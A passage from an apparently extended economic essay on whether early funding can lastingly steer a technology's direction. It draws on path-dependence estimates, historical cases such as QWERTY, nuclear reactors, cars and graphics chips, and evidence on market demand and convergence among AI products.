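| Research on different diseases | 0.07 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Clean and dirty cars | 0.19 | 2.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The main estimates use five-year periods. With ten-year periods, the products are 0.44 for automation, 0 for medicine and 0.36 for cars. All are below 1, so a temporary push should fade in all three fields. The highest figure for automation, 0.93, comes from an estimate limited to the mostly rich countries of the OECD. At that level, a lead would still fade, but slowly.

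But the method could hardly have produced a number above 1. Acemoglu did not measure sigma directly. For automation and medicine, he calculated it from delta and from chi (χ), which measures how strongly invention responds to a larger market:

σ = (1 + χ − δ) ÷ (1 + δχ − δ)

If chi is positive and delta is below 1, this formula always makes delta times sigma less than 1 (the condition simplifies to (1 − δ)² > 0). This is because the formula comes from an equation that holds only when neither technology takes over. The formula for cars has the same property.

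The evidence against lock-in is therefore that delta is well below 1, meaning that countries and companies that were ahead in a technology tended to lose part of their lead. But the 0.40 is not an independent measurement of how far automation is from locking in. If delta is 0.23, lock-in would require a sigma of more than about 4.3. Acemoglu's figure of 1.69 cannot rule that out, because it rests on the assumption that there is no lock-in.

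Delta may also be too low. The main estimates for cars allow for permanent differences between companies. A carmaker may have favoured electric vehicles for decades because of its managers' convictions, or because an early success gave it a permanent advantage. Allowing for permanent differences removes both effects from delta, although the second is what an early investor hopes for. When Acemoglu stopped making this allowance, delta in the ten-year data rose from 0.14 to 0.49.

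Comparing countries or companies also misses anything that affected all of them in the same way. If the whole world had locked into automation in the 1980s, the estimates would not show it. This is a serious gap, because people who want to steer transformative AI mostly care about the direction of the whole field.

### How far the market is from the best direction

When a push fades, technology returns to the balance the market would have produced, which is not necessarily a good one. Acemoglu used the same model to estimate how far that balance is from the best one for society. For automation, the difference comes from the harm to workers who lose their jobs, whose wages typically fall by about 15 percent. He combined this figure with an estimate of how many jobs robots eliminate and put automation's external cost at 7 percent.

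Path dependence and substitution amplify that cost:

(1 − 0.07)^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ)) = 0.93^(1.69 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.82

The socially best ratio of automation to other technology is therefore 18 percent below the market's. Without path dependence, the exponent would be 1.69 and the gap about 12 percent. The loss to society from the 18 percent gap is modest, about 1 percent of consumption. If the external cost is half as large, the gap shrinks to 9 percent and the loss to 0.2 percent.

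The gaps are bigger in medicine and cars. Medical companies charge higher markups (the margin of price over the cost of making one more unit) on treatments than on prevention. Acemoglu estimated that this alone makes the ratio of treatment technology to preventive technology more than twice what it should be. He also estimated that the ratio of dirty to clean car technology is about twice the best level, even counting only the climate damage within the United States. He warned that all these figures are uncertain, especially the external costs and the markups.

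A well-informed funder could therefore improve on the market, but a single investment will not close the gap permanently. A lasting change in incentives could, because the amplification also works in the funder's favour. A 1 percent increase in the relative market for automation shifts the long-run balance of invention towards it by about 1.14 percent. Similarly, a foundation that commits to buying diagnostic tools for rural clinics every year could permanently change what inventors work on, while a seed investment in the company that makes the tools would have only a temporary effect.

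This may also explain why wartime research had lasting effects. If the armed forces kept buying the new equipment after the war, inventors would have kept working on those technologies even without much path dependence. Alternatively, delta times sigma may have been above 1 for these technologies, and the war may have pushed them past a tipping point.

### What a temporary push can still do

On these estimates, early funding speeds up or delays technologies but does not lock them in. This difference in timing could still determine who benefits first, as when the nurses' tool reaches clinics three years early.

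A temporary push can also keep an alternative in development. Acemoglu notes that markets may invest in too few technologies, which leaves an economy poorly prepared when conditions change. Suppose all hospitals adopt automatic diagnosis, and a new law then requires a nurse to make the final decision. The hospitals would benefit if somebody had kept working on the assistant. An investor who funds it for this reason doesn't need it to overtake automatic diagnosis, but may have to keep paying for a long time.

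### Why AI might be different

Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, suggests that small differences can have larger effects during disruption, and compares today's decisions about AI with the spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century. His argument is about how institutions and prosperity develop, so it does not show that an investor can create such a difference. But several features of AI could make early leads last longer than they do for robots or cars.

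**Data feedback.** An AI product can improve by learning from its users' corrections, which attracts more users, who then supply more corrections. This raises delta if the data helps only one kind of product. Records of nurses' decisions would improve a diagnostic assistant but do little for a call-centre tool. But a general improvement in how models learn from corrections would help both.

**Network effects.** A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. The economic history entry *path dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, which is more valuable to a railway the more connecting lines use it. AI tools could work like this if hospitals needed compatible systems to share patients' records. The Santa Fe Institute cites Facebook's victory over Myspace as a case where a company that got ahead could go on to dominate. But the two companies offered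 similar services, so a market can lock in one company without settling which direction the technology takes.

**Scarce compute.** If chips are scarce, a company that is ahead can use its profits to reserve them and leave its rivals short. Scarcity can also hurt the leader, because growing demand raises the price of chips and makes the most compute-intensive uses of AI more expensive. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether companies buy chips at the current price or have already secured them through long-term contracts.

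**AI that helps build its successor** could raise delta more than anything else. If a company's current model does much of the research for its next one, being ahead directly speeds up its progress. With sigma at 1.69, delta would have to rise from 0.23 to about 0.59 for a lead to become self-sustaining.

Even this would not necessarily lock in a direction. If an AI that does research were equally good at improving call-centre and medical software, it would speed up both and leave their relative positions unchanged. It could also help a neglected technology catch up quickly once someone funded it. Early investors would have a lasting influence on what AI does only if the AI were much better at extending the line of work it came from than at starting a different one. AI that writes software may already have this advantage over other uses, because better software tools help people build the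 next generation of AI, while a better diagnostic assistant mostly helps patients.

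## Which early choices in past technologies proved lasting?

The QWERTY keyboard, light-water nuclear reactors, petrol cars and graphics chips for AI all took an early lead that lasted for years. Only the reactor choice can be traced to a single powerful decision-maker, the US Navy. Private investors helped pay for the first commercial typewriter and for graphics chips, but none was trying to decide how the world would type or which kind of AI would succeed.

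It is harder to say whether any of these early leads was a mistake. In theory, increasing returns can lock in an inferior technology, but the theory doesn't show how often this happens.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with the wrong technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that people often run together:

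- **First-degree path dependence:** an early choice is costly to reverse but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- **Second-degree path dependence:** the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third-degree path dependence:** people knew, or could have found out, that a better option was available and worth its cost, and still failed to take it.

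Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. It is hard to prove because the benefit of switching must exceed the cost. If a hospital's diagnostic system is slightly worse than a rival but replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth, the hospital is right to keep it. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of getting everybody to switch together. By that standard almost no lasting mistake qualifies, since almost any can be explained by the difficulty of organising a change.

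An early choice can also matter greatly without being an error. Suppose an assistant for nurses and a fully automatic diagnostic system would be equally good for society overall. Liebowitz and Margolis would call the choice between them harmless, but it could determine whether thousands of nurses keep their jobs.

### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the "promoter-venture capitalist" James Densmore joined Sholes's partnership that year and urged him on through six years of improvements. The metal typebars tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes kept rearranging the letters. In 1873 Densmore placed the manufacturing rights with the arms maker E. Remington and Sons, whose mechanics finished the keyboard layout.

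QWERTY's lead was tiny at first. Americans did not have many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival makers soon offered other layouts. One of these, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its first users learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices then wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY.

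David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which seemed to show that retraining typists on a layout designed by August Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. If so, keeping QWERTY was clearly an avoidable mistake.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), also discusses a Navy study that compared training on the two keyboards. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, and their speed rose by 75 percent. Another 18 received extra training on QWERTY, and their speed rose by 28 percent.

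But the Navy's researchers scored the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared each typist's first and last tests. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, and averaging the early tests alone cut the measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

The General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the US government, commissioned a more careful test in the 1950s. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who kept practising QWERTY. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6 percent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training.

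Even if that 2.6 percent gain is real, a typist who gave up 104 hours of work to learn Dvorak would have to type for 4,000 hours to make up the time (104 ÷ 0.026). That would take about eight years at two hours per working day, so most people are right not to switch. The calculation is different for a child who has learned neither layout, a case these retraining experiments did not test.

QWERTY also suited the machines of its day. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* calculates how often a typist copying *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would strike two neighbouring typebars in a row, which risked a jam. This would happen once every 14 words with an alphabetical keyboard, every 27 with Dvorak's and about every 860 with QWERTY. The comparison is a little unfair to Dvorak because it keeps Remington's way of linking keys to typebars, which another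 maker could have changed.

QWERTY looks like first-degree path dependence. At worst it is second-degree, because nobody in 1873 could have known how people would type once typebars stopped jamming.

### Light-water reactors

The choice of nuclear reactor design is a more plausible example of a costly mistake. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow neutrons, while heavy-water reactors use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. Either could have supplied civilian electricity after the Second World War.

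*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) draws on a 1990 history of nuclear reactors by the economist Robin Cowan. Heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run and were likely to be safer, but the US Navy chose light water for its submarines. Private companies then invested in light water for power stations because the Navy had already done so much to develop it. Light-water reactors kept improving while other designs fell behind. Canada was the exception and stayed with heavy water.

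Light-water reactors kept their lead because the industry had more experience with them. An electricity company that chose heavy water would have paid for early mistakes that later buyers could avoid, and few companies want to do that for their competitors. Compatibility did not matter as it did for typists, because a power station does not need its neighbours to use the same kind of reactor.

The Navy's choice may have been right for submarines, which need compact reactors, but it is less clear whether it led to an avoidable error on land. Canada's heavy water reactors show that another path was feasible. Their lower running costs in the early years do not prove that heavy water would have been cheaper overall after decades of equal investment, which it never received. Second-degree path dependence seems the safest label, though there is a reasonable case for third-degree.

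Gans also offers a model of why research gathers around a leader. Scientists choose between two designs, each of which may improve in a given period. Suppose design A has improved once and design B has not. If A improves again, it will sell well whatever happens to B, while B can at best catch up. With scientists split evenly and a 50 percent chance of progress on each design, a scientist working on A can expect to earn 2.2 times as much as one working on B. More scientists therefore move to A, so research concentrates on the leader even without switching costs.

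Acemoglu's estimates suggested the opposite, that researchers tend to move back towards the technology that is behind. Gans's result follows from the model's assumptions about pricing and has not been estimated from data, so it shows only that a lead can reinforce itself in this way.

Gans also warns that funding a neglected design as insurance isn't automatically the cautious choice. Having an alternative ready is useful if the leading design turns out to be harmful, but extra research on the leading design may make it so productive that it is still worth using despite the harm.

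### Petrol and electric cars

In the early twentieth century, drivers could buy either electric or petrol cars. Petrol won, but no single investor, company or government decided the outcome. Early electric cars had a short range, so petrol was probably the better choice for most buyers. Filling stations, mechanics and the industry's expertise then made it harder to switch back to electric cars.

The degree of path dependence in petrol cars has changed over time. At first nobody knew how much damage they would do, so the choice was second-degree path dependence at most. But Gans cites research on their pollution from as early as 1954, and large numbers of drivers began to switch away from petrol only recently. Governments could have taxed petrol more heavily in the meantime, so at least part of the delay looks avoidable.

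Cars also provide some of the best data on path dependence. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2012; final version 2016) studied car patents from 80 countries. To leave out trivial inventions, it counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. It found about 6,500 of these since 1978 for "clean" technologies, such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 18,500 for "dirty" ones, which improved the combustion engine.

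Companies that had produced more clean patents tended to produce more of them later, and the same was true of dirty patents. A company was also more likely to produce clean patents if its inventors worked in countries with a lot of clean patenting.

The paper's model gives one reason why past success in petrol cars encourages a company to keep improving them. A company that already makes petrol cars cheaply has less cost left to cut, which weakens its incentive to improve them further. But lower prices win customers from other carmakers, and an improvement is worth more to a company that sells more cars. The gain in sales is the stronger effect unless fuel makes up a very large part of the cost of motoring. Aghion and colleagues put ten years of fuel at about 64 percent of the price of an average new American car, with petrol at $4 a gallon. Even on a cautious assumption about how readily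 buyers switch between models, that is low enough for the sales effect to be stronger.

Fuel prices could still change a company's direction. When prices rose, companies produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones, and the effect on patents for fuel-efficient petrol engines was in between. Fuel prices vary mainly because of taxes, and carmakers sell in different mixes of countries, so a tax rise in one country affects some companies much more than others. This let Aghion and colleagues separate the effect of prices from worldwide trends.

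The carmakers' history therefore influenced their later choices but did not determine them. If the link is causal, an investor who funds a company's first clean patents can expect some more to follow. A fuel tax, by contrast, affects every carmaker in the market while it is in force.

### Graphics chips and the hardware lottery

A lack of suitable chips held back neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, for decades. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

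By the end of the 1980s, researchers had invented most of the methods needed for neural networks. But training a neural network means multiplying very large grids of numbers, which the ordinary processors of the time did badly. Those processors and the field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were better suited to symbolic AI, which reasons with written rules. Hooker argues that this fit helps explain why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long.

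Some people did try to build specialised machines. The Connection Machine appeared in 1985, but its maker, Thinking Machines, went bankrupt after losing funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Connection Machine and Japan's "fifth generation" computer project were mainly designed for logic programming, so they would not have helped neural networks much. Other chips were promising but too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market.

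Video games provided a market for graphics chips. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network needs. Researchers began using them for AI in the 2000s. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

For thirty years, researchers' habits and the equipment they happened to have favoured symbolic AI. It lost this advantage within about a decade because an industry with no interest in the dispute happened to produce hardware that suited a rival approach.

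Graphics chips may now be holding back other ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a design meant to help computers recognise an object from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's specialised AI chips. Developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and it paid off only if people used the chip for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for models that already have customers.

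*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models. Most of them are transformers, which usually write a passage one small piece at a time. Text diffusion models instead start with a rough version of the whole passage and refine it in steps. If chipmakers design their chips for transformers, text diffusion could lose even if it would have been better in the long run. The paper warns of this risk but does not measure it, and the outcome is not yet settled. Google demonstrated an experimental text diffusion model in May 2025.

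Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, also has serious rivals. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic uses both alongside Nvidia's. But these chips specialise in much the same arithmetic as Nvidia's. Even if they took most of Nvidia's business, designs such as capsule networks might run just as badly as before.

Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so nobody can say whether graphics chips led AI in a worse direction. If they did, the error was second-degree, because no one designing game chips in the 1990s could have been expected to foresee it.

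### Early leaders that lost

Many early leads disappeared. AltaVista and several other search engines were well established before Google's founders started their company in 1998. Nokia was the world's largest maker of smartphones when Apple released the iPhone in 2007, but by 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft. Neither lead had much to protect it, because people could try a new search engine in seconds and most replaced their phones every few years.

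In home video, Sony's Betamax lost to VHS even though, as Liebowitz and Margolis point out, it was the early leader. Sony began selling it in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. This example is more surprising because people often cite it as a case of lock-in, claiming that Betamax was the better format and lost through bad luck.

The main difference between the formats was cassette size. Sony had chosen a small one that was easy to carry, while the larger VHS cassette held more tape. The American electronics company RCA wanted to sell a machine that could record a whole football game, and within six weeks the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita had a VHS recorder that ran for four hours. RCA put it on sale in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers switched even though they benefited from having the same format as their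 friends.

Liebowitz and Margolis think investors are one reason inferior technologies seldom last. The owner of a better technology can afford to lose money on the first customers and recover it from later ones. They illustrate this with two towns competing for 100 firms. Town A is more attractive to the first arrivals, but town B would be better once many firms had moved in. A landowner in A could profitably spend up to 1,450 units of money on attracting firms, and a landowner in B could spend up to 2,090, so the landowner in the better town can outbid the other.

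On this argument, private investors steer technology towards whatever will eventually be most valuable to paying customers. This works only if the technology's owner can collect enough of the benefit, which clean-energy companies often could not.

### The trouble with famous cases

Historians write about QWERTY because it lasted. Suppose 100 technologies take an early lead and only five keep it. Four of those five could become famous case studies, and a reader who knew only the case studies would think that early leads nearly always last. The three AI laboratories present the same selection problem. People notice these cases because of how they turned out, so the cases are a poor guide to how often that outcome occurs.

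David saw this and wrote that the keyboard's story could not establish "how much of the world works this way", though he believed there were many more such cases to find. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in through laboratory experiments in which participants could stay with an inferior product or leave it. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no lasting lock-in and concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But their experiments did not include infrastructure such as filling stations, or the decades engineers can spend learning to build one kind of engine, both of which can make a technology harder to replace.

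A list of early leaders that later lost has the same problem, because Betamax and Nokia are famous for losing their lead. Some cases of lock-in may also have gone unnoticed because the alternative was abandoned too early to leave a record. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s but never managed to build it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Nobody would know that anything had been missing if engineers had not rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later.

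In their patent study, Aghion and colleagues largely avoid this trap within the car industry because they follow inventors of both clean and dirty technologies, whether or not those inventors became famous. They found path dependence that fuel prices can shift. They chose the car industry partly because electric and petrol cars are close substitutes, which makes path dependence more likely, so it may be weaker in other industries.

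### Investors, governments and customers

| Technology | Who made the decisive early choice | Likely degree of path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY keyboard | An inventor, a venture investor and a manufacturer | First |
| Light-water reactors | The US Navy | Second, possibly third |
| Petrol cars | Many separate buyers and carmakers | Second at first, later partly third |
| Graphics chips in AI | Chipmakers and people who played video games | Unknown, at most second |

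The keyboard is the only case in which a private investor, Densmore, was close to the decisive choice. Without him, Sholes might have given up, and another typewriter with a different layout might have reached the market first. But Densmore wanted a machine that worked and sold, and the order of the letters was a by-product. Venture investors also backed Nvidia in 1993, when its business was graphics for games and other companies were making similar chips.

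Customers mattered more often than investors. Offices that wanted trained typists helped spread QWERTY, drivers preferred petrol, and gamers paid for the chips that AI researchers later used. In home video, one large customer, RCA, got the product changed in six weeks. Four or five famous cases are too few to show reliably how often each group matters, but they offer little support for the idea that early investors usually choose a technology's path.

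The Navy had the most influence because, like the wartime government with radar, it was both funder and customer. It paid to develop light-water reactors and then used them in its own submarines, so the design was already well ahead of the alternatives before it needed commercial buyers. Few early investors in AI can both fund a technology and be its customer.

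## Would market demand produce the same AI anyway?

Market demand would probably produce most of the AI that businesses and consumers already pay for, whoever funds it early. Companies with very different backers now sell similar chat assistants and coding tools, and drug companies develop more products for growing markets. But demand has much less effect on early research and gives companies little reason to serve people who cannot pay.

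The argument against early funders having much influence is that if one investor turns down a profitable use of AI, another will fund it. If one team fails, another is probably working on the same idea, and once a product sells, competitors copy it. On this view, an investor in the call-centre tool would change who owns it and perhaps when it arrives, but call centres would automate anyway.

### The Mechanize essay

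Barnett and colleagues have written the fullest recent statement of this view. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" regardless of what people choose now. This is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and people mostly adapt to it. Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize to automate work, so they gain if engineers believe that automation is inevitable.

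Part of their argument is that each invention depends on earlier ones and follows quickly once those exist. For example, nobody could build a telescope until people had learned to grind lenses. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

That two-year gap is weak evidence that GPT-4 was inevitable. The gap would be the same if one unusually determined company had built such a model long before anyone else would have tried. Google and Anthropic took about another year to release models of similar ability, and they might have taken longer if they hadn't been trying to catch up with OpenAI.

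Barnett and colleagues also point out that isolated societies often invent the same things. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a civilisation that had developed separately for more than 10,000 years and also had irrigation, street grids and currency. Drago, who co-founded an AI start-up and so has a commercial interest too, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, though people can push wheelbarrows without them. The example shows that people can know how to make something useful and still not use it. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which watch each other constantly and can copy a rival's product within months.

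Barnett and colleagues concede that people can restrain a technology if something else works about as well for nearly the same price. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they say this is because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to disprove, since any technology that people hold back can be called not useful enough.

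Barnett and colleagues do at least make a prediction about AI. They expect full automation to win out in nearly every job because it doesn't need a person present. A vacuum cleaner still needs someone in every room, they argue, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended. Even if they are right, their forecast is about the long run and leaves open whether rural clinics will get a diagnostic tool this decade or the next.

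Drago thinks it is inconsistent to call automation inevitable while recruiting engineers to build it. But Barnett and colleagues accept that people can speed up or delay a technology, so the engineers might only make automation arrive sooner, and the same could be true of early investors.

### How often do several teams make the same discovery?

Funding the first inventor changes little if someone else would usually have invented the same thing soon after. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium.

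Lemley (2011) argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at about the same time. One reason is demand. If people suddenly want online social networks, many programmers will try to build them. Lemley draws on a 1922 study by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas that listed 148 simultaneous inventions. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 and noted that others had repeatedly identified the pattern before him, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025).

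Critics dispute some of these cases. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) concludes that none of the examples it checked was nearly simultaneous. A more basic problem is that a list of shared discoveries cannot show how common they are, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made.

Clancy reviews attempts to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure they work out in a shared database, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 percent of the proteins.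 Formal disputes between rival inventors at the US patent office affected only about 0.02 percent of patents.

Individual cases differ widely from these averages. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group, because scientists could see in advance that it was important. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance each year of occurring to somebody else, compared with 2 to 3 percent for an ordinary one. The table extends this calculation and adds a 50 percent row for an idea that many companies are racing to develop.

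| Chance each year that somebody else makes the discovery | Chance that nobody has after 5 years | Chance that nobody has after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | Less than 0.001% |

An automatic call-centre agent surely belongs near the bottom of the table, because companies would obviously pay for one. A tool that asks rural patients about their symptoms in a language with little written text might belong near the top. Even if there were a 10 percent chance each year of another inventor appearing, the chance that one had appeared would not pass 50 percent until the seventh year, which is a long delay for a sick patient.

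The calculation assumes a constant annual chance, but for AI the chance may be rising as research tools let more people try more ideas. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the twigs are not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance only becomes clear later, because few people look for them at the time.

### What medicines show about demand

Inventors may respond to demand, but good inventions also create it, so it is hard to tell which came first. A new heart drug, for example, can enlarge the market for heart drugs. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem by using changes in demand that came from the ageing of the American population after the baby boom, which new drugs did not cause.

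They sorted drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from 1996 to 1998 to find how much people of each age spent on each category. Holding those spending patterns fixed, they calculated how much changes in the population's age and income would have expanded or shrunk each market between 1970 and 2000. They then compared these changes with the number of new drugs that regulators approved. As the baby boomers reached middle age, companies brought out more drugs for the middle-aged and fewer for the young.

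Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 percent increase in a drug category's potential market led to about 4 percent more new drugs, not counting generics. Actual drug use also rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent increase in the potential market, so new drugs grew only about as fast as use. The result is mainly about the direction of drug development, because it compares categories with each other. When they did not adjust for overall trends, the effect fell from 4 percent to about 0.2 percent, though other changes over the period may account for part of the drop.

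Acemoglu and Linn's estimate weakens under some checks. When they gave small drug categories as much weight as large ones, the effect on new drugs fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out antibiotics had a similar result. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response, with a 1 percent larger market producing about 0.25 percent more new drugs. On that estimate, doubling a market would increase the number of new drugs by about 19 percent, compared with 100 percent if new drugs grew in proportion to the market.

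*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied sudden changes in demand for vaccines. In 1991 American health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began covering flu vaccination. A third policy, from 1986, protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. Officials wanted more people to use existing vaccines, but the policies also made it more profitable to develop new ones.

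Using data from 1983 to 1999, Finkelstein compared the six affected diseases with as many as 26 others. The policies added about 1.2 new clinical trials per disease per year to an earlier average of about 0.5, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase. The increase began within about a year and lasted to the end of the data, so companies were probably doing more than bringing forward trials they had already planned.

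Companies could react this quickly because they already had usable vaccines. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, which come earlier in development, although the data on both were poor. *Market Size and Research* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, 2021) similarly found that after Medicare began covering prescription drugs, the larger market had no detectable effect on biomedical research over the next decade, apart from limited signs of a response among company scientists doing applied work.

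Demand strongly influences which products companies finish and has much less effect on the science they start from. The medical studies support the view that somebody would have built a call-centre agent once capable language models existed, but they do not show that demand for such agents would have produced the models.

### Different backers, similar products

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba all sold chat assistants and coding agents, which are programs that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Their funding had come from different sources. Donors paid for OpenAI's first work, investors who feared an AI catastrophe paid for Anthropic's, and Google and Alibaba could fund AI from their existing businesses. If early backers determined what AI companies make, these four should have sold different things.

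The products also appeared within months of each other. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following April Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu had released or unveiled rivals. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. OpenAI followed with a version of Codex in April, Google with Gemini CLI in June and Alibaba with Qwen Code in July.

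Smaller companies have converged as well. Ace Waves in Lithuania, Karta AI in India and Sierra in the United States all sell AI agents that deal with customers. Their languages and clients differ, but each product replaces work that companies already pay people to do.

Several of Anthropic's first investors worried that AI was advancing too fast, but the company still built a product that speeds up software development, including the development of AI. Market demand explains this better than the investors' wishes do. Businesses spend heavily on programmers, and customers can often tell within minutes whether code works.

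One objection is that the companies' backers overlap. Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's main early corporate investor, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Shared investors and staff could make American companies similar even without strong demand. But they cannot explain why Alibaba, which has different owners, ended up with much the same products.

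AI products can be similar because one company copied another. Alibaba made Qwen Code by adapting the code Google had published for Gemini CLI, so the similarity between the two products is no evidence that separate teams would have arrived at the same design. The example shows that followers copy what sells, but not whether the leader had to choose that direction.

Drago thinks the leader's choices could easily have been different. Google published its transformer research when secrecy might have been more profitable. Donors supported OpenAI without expecting a return. According to Drago, most people at OpenAI did not think ChatGPT would succeed. If so, ChatGPT was what Clancy calls a fragile idea, one whose importance became clear only afterwards.

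Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021, and Anthropic had held back its own, so at least three companies had something like ChatGPT before the public did. OpenAI's early funders may have brought chat assistants forward by a year or two, but the other companies were unlikely to keep theirs private for long. Drago's larger claim, that choices like these brought general AI decades closer, relies partly on experts having shortened their forecasts tenfold since 2020. But the experts may have done so because their 2020 forecasts were wrong.

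Similar products can also differ in ways that matter. Alibaba has let anyone download and run many of its models, while Anthropic has kept its Claude models private. A clinic with a poor internet connection could run a small downloaded model on its own computer, but not Claude.

Convergence is also easiest to see where demand is strongest. If one of 50 companies making coding agents closes, customers can switch to one of the other 49, but patients may have no alternative if the only company making a diagnostic tool for a rural language closes. The choice of funder should therefore matter more for such tools, although nobody has counted AI products in enough small markets to measure how much more.

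### When demand chooses badly

Demand can decide what companies build without leading them to build the most useful things. The vaccine policies had both wasteful and useful results. Hepatitis B vaccines already worked in about 95 percent of people, and companies researching new ones were mostly trying to take customers from each other, so Finkelstein judged the extra $20 million a year of research to be wasted. The best flu vaccine worked in only 58 percent of people, and the larger market probably helped produce one that worked in 85 percent of healthy adults. Finkelstein valued the benefits at $4.3 billion a year or more.

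Acemoglu's estimates pointed to sizable distortions in automation, medicine and cars. He attributes them to several causes, including markups and externalities such as the harm to workers who lose their jobs. His example of a high-markup treatment is Yervoy, a skin-cancer drug approved in 2011 that cost $120,000 a course and extended life by about four months.

Markups could misdirect AI in the same way. Suppose two tools each have a million users and cost $20 per user to run. The call-centre tool is worth $120 to each user and sells for $100, so it earns $80 million. The clinic tool is worth $200 to each user, but poor clinics can pay only $25 per user, so it earns $5 million. A company choosing by profit would build the call-centre tool, even though the clinic tool creates more value after running costs ($180 million, compared with $100 million).

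Fashions among researchers can also affect which AI gets built. Acemoglu says that many AI researchers most admire systems that match people at a task, which encourages them to work on replacing people rather than helping them. He did not try to measure this effect, because it is hard to tell a fad from a promising field. If he is right, the industry's direction partly reflects what researchers find exciting, and a funder might be able to change that by making other work prestigious.

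Barnett and colleagues would answer that full automation is good as well as inevitable, since it could bring great wealth and longer lives. But even if automation brings these gains, its products could still arrive in a bad order, with refund agents coming years before diagnostic tools.

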